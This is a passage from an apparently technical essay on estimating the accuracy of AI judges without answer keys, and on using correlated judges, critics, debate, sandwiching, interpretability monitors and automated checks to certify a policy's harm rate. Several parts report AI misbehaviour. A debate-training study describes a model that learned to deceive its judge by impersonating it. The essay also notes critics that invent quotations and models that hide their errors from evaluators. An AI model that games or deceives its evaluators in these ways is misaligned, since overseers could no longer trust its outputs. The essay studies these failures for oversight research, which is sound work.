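Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. Without an answer key, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. These miss rates were very close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed.

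For a reference policy, two kinds of prompt could serve as the two groups, but only if the judges err at the same rates on both. Fiedler's results on exam questions show that this condition can fail. The independence assumption is a bigger worry. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example succeeded even though it didn't meet that standard very well, since both tests measured a reaction in the skin of the arm. Three language models reading the same patch don't meet it well either.

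Each solution also has a mirror image that fits the votes equally well, in which good and bad outputs are swapped and every judge is wrong where it was right and right where it was wrong. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model judges, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. Both choices rely on an assumption that the votes can't confirm.

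### The three-judge solution

With three judges, one set of outputs is enough. Take the simplest case, in which half the outputs are good and each judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be their accuracies. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, judges 1 and 2 agree on a share

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the outputs. Doubling this and subtracting one gives a simple product:

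c₁₂ = 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give c₁₃ and c₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ leaves (2p₁ − 1)², so

p₁ = ½ · (1 + √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃)).

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, which gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for judges 1, 2 and 3.

Agreement rates are not enough to estimate accuracy when judges recognize good outputs better than bad ones, as many model judges do. For example, if three judges ignore the outputs and each approves a random 99% of them, each is right half the time when half the outputs are good. But any two agree on 98% of outputs, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 99%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, found this mistake in an earlier published solution, which multiplied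 overall error rates as though they were the same for both labels.

The remedy is to count all eight patterns of votes that three judges can produce. These supply seven independent numbers, which match the seven unknowns: the share g of good outputs, and each judge's approval rates for good and for bad outputs. Let Δ₁₂ be the share of outputs that judges 1 and 2 both approve, minus the product of their separate approval rates. Let T be the average of the product (v₁ − a₁)(v₂ − a₂)(v₃ − a₃), where each v is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and each a is that judge's approval rate. Then

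g = ½ · [1 − T / √(T² + 4Δ₁₂Δ₁₃Δ₂₃)].

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proved that when judges are independent, only two solutions remain, the true one and its mirror image. For the judges who approve at random, T and every Δ are zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is right because their votes contain no information.

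If independence holds, this method could save far more labeling than any correction that uses trusted labels. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and each of three judges flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Among a million outputs, all three would flag about 73 of the 100 harmful ones and only one harmless one. A developer could estimate the harm rate from such counts without hiring anyone, while measuring so low a rate with trusted labels takes tens of thousands of them. The calculation also implies that all three judges missed an expected 0.1 harmful outputs, so probably none. But nobody has checked the 970,000 outputs that no judge flagged, so that conclusion rests entirely on the independence assumption.

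### Shared blind spots look like skill

Suppose three judges are each independently right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the outputs, and all three are wrong on the remaining tenth. Each judge's true accuracy is 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. Any two judges agree on 82% of the first nine-tenths and on all of the remaining tenth, or 83.8% overall. Then c is 0.676 for every pair, and the formula gives an accuracy of ½ · (1 + √0.676), or 91%.

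Without the blind spot, the judges would have been 90% accurate and the formula would have estimated 90%. The blind spot lowered their accuracy by nine points but raised the estimate by one. The estimate rose because the method treats all agreement beyond chance as evidence that both judges are right, even when they agree because they made the same mistake.

The result is worse if only two judges share the blind spot and the third is right 90% of the time on everything.

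| Judges | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot: all three | 90% | 90% |
| All three share it | 81% | 91% |
| Two share it: those two | 81% | 91% |
| Two share it: the third judge | 90% | 80% |

In the last case, the method reverses the judges' ranking. The third judge correctly disagrees with the other two on the outputs they both get wrong, but the formula lowers that judge's estimated accuracy as a result. A Dawid–Skene model that weighted votes by these estimates would give the best judge the least influence. The problem is old in medical statistics, where *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied how dependent errors affect such estimates.

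### What disagreement can rule out

Some conclusions don't require assuming that the judges are independent. If two judges give opposite yes/no verdicts on 20% of outputs, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those outputs, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%, and they can't both be 95% accurate. If they agree on every output, they could both be right every time or wrong every time.

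*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this asymmetry into a general method for listing every evaluation of the judges that is consistent with their votes. An evaluation of one judge on a yes/no test consists of three numbers: how many outputs are good, how many of those the judge approved, and how many of the bad ones the judge rejected. For ten outputs, there are 286 such combinations.

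Now suppose the judge approved four outputs and rejected six. At most four approvals and six rejections can be correct, which leaves 210 evaluations. The numbers must also add up. If seven outputs are good and only one rejection was correct, the judge rejected five good outputs, so exactly two approvals were correct. In general, the numbers of correct approvals and correct rejections determine the number of good outputs. There are five possibilities for the approvals (zero to four) and seven for the rejections (zero to six), so 35 evaluations remain.

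Removing the combinations that contradict the votes cuts the number from 286 to 35 but doesn't narrow the harm rate at all. The remaining 35 include one in which the judge was always right and one in which the judge was always wrong, and the number of good outputs can still be anything from zero to ten.

Comparing two judges can show that at least one of them fails a required standard, even without an answer key. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm that goes off when no possible number of good outputs would allow all the judges to meet the standard. For example, the standard might be to judge more than half the good outputs and more than half the bad ones correctly. If one judge approves 90 of 100 outputs and the other approves 20, they can't both meet it. The second judge approved only 20 outputs, so it can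 meet the standard only if fewer than 40 are good. The first rejected only ten, so it can meet the standard only if fewer than 20 are bad, which means more than 80 are good. The alarm can't identify which judge is failing, and it doesn't go off if both fail in the same way.

The 2025 paper applies the idea to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, in which a grader picks the better of two chatbot answers or calls a tie. The benchmark's authors picked the first answer 5 times, picked the second 10 times and called a tie 10 times. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders score above about 45% on all three kinds of comparison, so any stricter standard would set off the alarm.

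The published totals support only a weaker alarm. If the correct answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, both graders could have been right on at least two-thirds of each kind. For both to beat two-thirds on every kind, there could be at most 5 firsts and 4 ties, given GPT-4's totals, and at most 14 seconds, given the authors' totals. Those limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons. The alarm therefore goes off only if a developer requires more than two-thirds accuracy on each kind. A developer who required 50% would get no alarm, even though GPT-4 recognized hardly any of the seven comparisons that human experts had called ties.

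### When votes can reveal dependence

The judges' independence can sometimes be tested without labels. In Corrada-Emmanuel's test of three classifiers on 1,000 records, two of them made correlated errors, and the formula for g required the square root of a negative number. Independent judges could not have produced those votes. An irrational result is also a sign of dependence, because the true share in a finite sample is a ratio of whole numbers. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call this a nearly perfect detector of dependence but concede that it has limited practical use, since real samples almost always contain some correlation.

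With four judges, a developer can apply the formula to each of the four trios and compare the estimates. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tried this on standard classification datasets, using different algorithms and training each classifier on different features. On a synthetic dataset where the errors were almost uncorrelated, the estimates of each classifier's accuracy agreed to about one percentage point and were close to the truth. On a spam dataset, errors were correlated for one label, and the estimates for that label disagreed. The team conjectured that if all four trios give consistent estimates, the errors must be uncorrelated.

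A blind spot provides a counterexample. Take 100,000 patches in the proportions of the code reviewer example: 60,000 sound, 10,000 with the hidden bug and 30,000 visibly bad. Four judges each approve 90% of the sound patches, 90% of the buggy ones and 10% of the visibly bad ones, independently within each group. Because they treat buggy patches exactly like sound ones, their votes look like those of independent judges facing 70,000 good patches and 30,000 bad ones. The votes of any trio therefore give an estimate that 70% of the patches are good and that the judges are 90% accurate. The true share is 60%, and the errors are strongly correlated. Each judge approves 30% of all bad patches, buggy or visibly bad, so if their errors were independent, any two judges would both approve 9% of them. Instead, they both approve 21%. The trios' estimates are consistent because the votes only separate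 patches that look good to these judges from patches that look bad, and the buggy patches look good to them.

Adding one judge that can detect the bug doesn't help. Suppose a developer adds a program to two of the original judges. The program runs each patch on many files and is right 90% of the time on every kind of patch. The formula still gives 70% good patches, and it estimates that the program wrongly rejects 21% of them, when the true figure is 10%. Adding a second program with independent errors exposes the problem, because trios with two readers and one program give 70%, while trios with one reader and two programs give 60%. The developer can't tell from the votes which estimate is right, since both programs might wrongly reject the same good patches. But the developer now knows that some of the judges' errors aren't independent, and can ask engineers to examine a few of the patches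 that both readers approve and both programs reject.

Numerical scores have the same weakness. Judge i's score is Uᵢ = V + Xᵢ, so the difference between two judges' scores is Xᵢ − Xⱼ. The true value V cancels, so the method needs no answer key, but any error that both judges share cancels too. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues proved that four judges pass the consistency test if the covariances between their errors are all equal, which they call an unlikely balance. A shared blind spot produces that balance, because adding the same 6 points to every judge's score for the same patches adds the same amount to the covariance of every pair.

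### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same errors, even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Across 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Models can also choose the same wrong answer because the question invites that mistake, but the cause doesn't matter for a certificate, because the judges are still wrong together.

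To measure what a panel of judges is worth, several teams use an effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0 the panel is worth all n votes. As n grows, its worth approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked models mainly whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked them to pick the better of two responses.

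| Panel | Judges | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li and colleagues: a large mixed panel | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 |

On Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges, and the Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of gaps like this one. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, but people often disagree about these questions, so some of the shared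 errors may be defensible readings.

The results for the three frontier models are harder to dismiss, because each model was right on 91–93% of the comparisons. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Faulty labels may explain part of this, because accurate judges would all seem to err wherever a label was wrong. If 4% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, this alone could produce a correlation of nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed their results, but they checked this on the small open models, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

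Judges that differ more share fewer errors. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate class of judge, and found that their errors were also correlated. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

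A reference policy is usually a language model too, so judges may share its mistakes as well as one another's. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted flaws in good responses and had models revise them, with or without a hint about the problem. They then asked one model to choose between a revision that had fixed the flaw and one that had not. It chose correctly 88% of the time for flaws it could fix without a hint, and 72% of the time for flaws it could fix only with one. The gap may exist because some flaws are harder for everyone, but a model's verdicts are still least trustworthy on the flaws it leaves in its own work.

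### What the votes can certify

If judges disagree enough, their votes alone can refute a claim that they are good, assuming only that a right answer exists. The votes can confirm such a claim only if the judges' errors are independent given the right answer, and measurements on current language models contradict that assumption.

Part of the method would still be usable under the weaker premise that the judges' errors are independent except on some flawed outputs that they all treat as sound. Let b be the share of the reference's outputs with such flaws, and let h be the share that the vote pattern identifies as bad. The reference's harm rate is then h + b. In the example with 100,000 patches, h is 30% and b is 10%. The judges would produce the same votes, and the same h, if b were zero or 70%, so a limit on b has to come from another source. For the 1% certificate under a ratio cap of 100,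 h + b would have to be below one in 10,000.

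## Helping the evaluator with critics, debate and internal readings

A whole panel of judges can miss some flaws that are easy to recognize once someone points them out. The code reviewer would reject the buggy patch as soon as they saw it drop a record, and only needs someone to suggest testing it on a file of the right length. AI helpers might make such suggestions for far more outputs than engineers could study for a day each.

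How much this helps a certificate depends on the catch rate, c, the share of the reference's harmful outputs that evaluators recognize with help. If they never reject a sound output, the true harm rate is the share they reject divided by c. An audit that finds nothing in 30,000 outputs then puts the harm rate at no more than 1 in 9,000 if c is 90%, and no more than 1 in 1,000 if c is 10%. The help can therefore be far from perfect, but the audit certifies nothing unless someone knows a lower limit on c that is above zero.

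### Critiques

A critic is a model that reads a prompt and an output and lists possible flaws for the evaluator to read before giving a verdict. A critique raises the catch rate only if the critic notices flaws that the evaluator misses and the evaluator can tell real flaws from invented ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes early work from 2022 and 2024, which found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though critics also invented problems. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics, but their outputs were harder to criticize.

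In their own experiment, weaker models judged the work of stronger ones on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. The judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the solution was correct. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identified correct solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. The table compares judges that heard both sides with judges that heard only the proposer, and gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

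| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3–14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | none | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | none | 67% → 53% |

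On the three pairs that gained, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many good solutions as before. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In 94–99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full exchange, so an auditor could request one critique per output and skip the rebuttals.

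On the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also treated the critic's opinion as testimony and often stopped checking. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. They also found that most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, so even on the successful pairs, a judge who follows the critic will miss many of the flaws the critic misses.

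A critic can't point out a flaw without the evidence that would reveal it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't contain the answer. A model judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one of them included a price per square foot.

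On a larger benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Without the source, the most expensive judge did worse than the cheapest judge did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. A helper that finds the right passage could therefore help more than a cleverer judge. For the medical answer that leaves out a drug interaction, that passage is the warning about the interaction, but the answer contains nothing that would lead the helper to look for it.

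### Debate and its guarantee

In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts before a weaker judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large code change. One model claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The other traces the function to defend it. The dispute narrows to one library call, then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

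A dishonest debater can prevent this narrowing by splitting a false claim into parts so that nobody can find which part is false. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but neither can find which range contains a factor, so her opponent Bob doesn't know which claim to attack.

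Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the false part:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into q smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, states whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn.
4. After d levels, a human judge rules on one of the smallest claims.

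Alice scores when she is right about the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses whatever she gains. In the prime number example, Bob can assign each range the same small chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't gain from his uncertainty. She also receives an opening reward when her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

The main theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An argument has stability ρ if, when each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10.

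The theorem gives two limits on Alice's reward:

- Suppose that Alice can answer every claim in a breakdown correctly and that the breakdown is stable, with each condition failing on at most a share γ of questions. Then an honest Alice has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most Pr(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is any small positive margin. Bob's computation, counted in calls to Alice's own strategy, grows in proportion to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² for questions of length n.

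Wrong answers therefore receive less reward on average than honest ones. If no stable breakdown exists, Alice's reward falls below a known level, so developers can see that the training has failed. An early version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

A second theorem uses these rewards to guarantee a level of accuracy. If both conditions hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For the question "Is this output of the reference harmful?", with ρ = 4 and three levels of breakdown, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires the conditions to hold on all but one question in 25,600. Bringing errors below one in 10,000 would require them to hold on all but one in about 13 million,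 and nobody knows how to check that for ordinary prompts.

The theorem's assumption about the judge matters even more for a certificate. It models the judge as an oracle whose verdicts on the smallest claims are correct by definition. Debate can replace one large judgment with a few small ones, but the evaluators still have to get the small ones right. For the buggy patch, the smallest claim might be that the program returned 1,000 records from a certain file, and any judge can count them. For the medical answer, it might be that two drugs are safe together. If the judges wrongly believe they are, debate leads to the answer that this belief implies, and that answer counts as correct under the theorem.

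### What debate has done in experiments

Early debate experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, but mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

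In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it near 50%. On a related subtopic that had not been debated, accuracy rose by 8 points, but this was not statistically significant.

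Evaluators who are right 57.6% of the time are still a weak basis for a certificate, since guessing would score 50%. The test was hard because the topics were chosen to be unfamiliar and about half of the participants began with a false general belief. Letting several people vote, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

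Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) asked 369 people to name the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In most debates, the team had rewritten one side's arguments in a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points toward that side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person. The team kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so the figure describes arguments selected for their effect, much as training would select them.

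Weak judges may do better when their advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers settled their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger groups did about 3% worse.

The largest recent test used debate as a training signal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the judge read only the solution, the trained model soon learned to deceive it. 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same network also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's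 verdicts then stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward.

The critic could deceive the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the team weakened the judge, even short critiques contained invented quotations and false claims that the solution had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce such deception by default unless developers restrict the players.

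*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using these protocols in production. Developers may be waiting for better results before relying on them.

### Sandwiching

Researchers measure how much a form of help achieves with sandwiching, an experiment in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, the supervisors are non-experts who can't do the task or check the model on their own, but who have the help being tested. Experts who can judge the result reliably join only at the end. The remaining gap between the non-experts' results and those under expert supervision shows how far the help falls short.

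A person working with a model can score well without evaluating the model well. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses on the others, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, including 70% of the ones this person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 82%. That is higher than either scores alone, even though the person corrected the model only on questions they could already answer.

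Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy in data from a 2022 sandwiching experiment in which people who talked with a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The team then tested 192 people on questions about unfamiliar subjects, which GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Showing participants arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not help overall. In a second study, people grew more confident in the model's answers, even wrong ones, after researching them online.

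For a certificate, the main limit of sandwiching is that it treats the experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts don't know about a drug interaction, a non-expert whose critic finds it will be marked wrong, and one who misses it will be marked right. The experiment can therefore measure a catch rate only for flaws that experts recognize. Measuring that rate on the reference's own outputs requires the trusted labels that the helper was supposed to save. A few hundred of these labels might still be worth buying, because we could use them to test whether cheaper, assisted evaluators can take over the search for such flaws in the other 30,000 outputs.

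### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can feed these to a probe, which gives a score such as the chance that the model is writing something false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer method that turns an activation into readable text. Before Claude Opus 4.6 finished a rhyming couplet, for example, this text showed that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit".

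These readings could reveal a flaw that no reader of the output would notice, if the model's activity differs between flawed and sound outputs and the tool reports that difference correctly. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, notes that the decoded text can contain false claims and varies with the layer examined, so an auditor should confirm a finding by other means. It also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking readings, because this would teach them to satisfy the reader.

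Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but its interpretability team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The same update reports that the team has shifted from seeking a full account of how networks work to safety uses that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for an ordinary monitor to read. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

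A positive reading is stronger evidence than a negative one. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, who is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". The same is true of flaws in a reference's outputs. If the activations show that a model is giving an answer it represents as false, an evaluator has a good reason to investigate. But a reference that learned the buggy file-reading code from thousands of programs with the same bug may process it exactly as it processes correct code, leaving no difference for any tool to detect. Wen and colleagues' failed probe shows that a method with excellent results on one kind of flaw can miss another.

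### What a helper inherits

A critic may share the blind spot it is supposed to expose. Suppose its developers train it on whether people find its critiques useful. It warns of a dangerous drug interaction, but the raters believe the drugs are safe together and mark the warning as a false alarm. After enough such ratings, the critic will stop giving that warning. Its silence then looks like independent confirmation that the drugs are safe, even though it comes from the evaluators' own mistake.

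Kenton and colleagues trained critics in two ways, both using true labels for the solutions. Critics rewarded for the accuracy of their own verdicts learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, while those rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or inconsistent. An auditor might therefore learn more from a critic's own verdict than from its effect on the judge. However, training a critic to give accurate verdicts requires true labels, which are easy to get in mathematics but scarce in medicine.

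A critic built from the reference may instead miss mistakes that it would make itself, though not all of them. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the strong models solved 60–74% of the problems and correctly judged 76–91% of proposed solutions. Approving every solution would have scored only about as high as the solving rate, so the models recognized some of their own errors. Using a critic from another company should help further, but only partly, because models from different companies also make correlated errors.

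Defenders of assisted evaluation can reply that a helper can have blind spots as long as it makes flaws easier to find than to hide, and that a reference's ordinary outputs aren't designed to hide flaws. Much of the evidence supports them. The manipulative arguments in the detective stories and the impersonation in the mathematics experiment came from deliberate rewriting or from training against a judge, and a supervised fine-tuned reference has undergone neither. In Wen and colleagues' study, the reference's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The estimator in the debate theorem has to withstand any dishonest strategy, which is more than an audit of such a reference requires.

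The reply is weaker for flaws that are hard to find even when nobody has hidden them, such as omissions and bugs that programmers have copied for years. It also doesn't cover a reference taken from an earlier round of reinforcement learning, which may already have learned to hide its errors. A helper can also be deceptive itself. Auditors of an ordinary reference would do better with a critic not trained to win arguments, as long as the evaluator checks each objection before accepting it.

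An objection that evaluators can check for themselves is useful no matter what faults the critic has, or who trained it and why. For example, if the critic names a file that makes the patch lose a record, evaluators can run the patch on that file. Each confirmed flaw raises the lower limit on the reference's harm rate. An upper limit still depends on the catch rate, which agreement between the critic and the evaluators can't establish.

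## Tasks whose outcomes can be checked

Evaluators can settle whether a patch drops a record from a file by running it and counting the records that come out, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Proof checkers, test suites, laboratory measurements and later events can settle other questions in the same way. Quick, easily obtained answers weaken step 1 of the circularity argument, and slower ones can still refute step 4 if they arrive in time for an audit of the reference.

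### What each kind of check leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main fields where programs can check answers: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games. It says the key advantage of such checks is that they have no reward-model error, and it names one remaining failure, where an output passes the check without being correct. This is still evaluator error, because the check is now the evaluator and a wrong output that passes is a false positive.

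| Check | What it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows, from the axioms to the stated theorem | Whether the theorem expresses what the designers wanted |
| Test suite | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | All other inputs, including an attacker's |
| Laboratory measurement | One quantity, under the conditions of the experiment | Other effects and other conditions |
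| Later event | What happened after someone used the output | What would have happened otherwise |

Suppose a company proves that its sorting program always returns a list in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the same theorem, unless the theorem also requires the program to keep every item. Similarly, a login page can pass every test with ordinary names and passwords and still let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code into the name field.

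*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls checks of this kind one-sided, because they can reliably refute some bad answers but can't certify good ones. For example, a correct program must pass all the public unit tests, but an incorrect one may pass them too. The failures these checks find, like a critic's confirmed objections, give only a lower bound on the reference's harm rate. One-sided checks are also risky to use as rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a model may learn to bluff if it can game the program that grades it. Two rewards with the same expected payoff at the start of training could lead to opposite results.

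Checks can also reject correct outputs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog, and used simulation to decide which designs were faulty. In six of 120 pairs, the design labeled faulty worked exactly like the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers seemed to miss. Most models also appeared to miss 30–50% of one code generator's bugs. After Mahmud removed three of the mislabeled designs, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's remaining bugs. A developer therefore has to examine both the evaluators and the check when they disagree.

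### Conformal policy control, step by step

Suppose now that a check is good enough to provide a correct record of the reference's failures. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, uses such a record to decide how far an optimized policy may move from the reference. Conformal methods set a threshold from past examples so that a guarantee holds without a statistical model of the data. This one has five steps:

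1. The safe reference, π₀, produces outputs, and the developer records a loss for each: 1 if the output broke a rule, 0 if it didn't.
2. The developer trains an optimized policy, π, by any method, and sets aside part of the record for calibration.
3. For a number λ, the clip level, the developer defines a clipped policy with probabilities min(π, λπ₀)/ψ, where ψ is whatever total makes them sum to one.
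4. Starting from the smallest λ, the developer estimates the clipped policy's average loss from the calibration record, and stops before the first λ at which the estimate exceeds the tolerance α.
5. In use, rejection sampling produces outputs from the clipped policy.

(Prinster and colleagues write β for the clip level, but here β already stands for the price of the KL penalty.)

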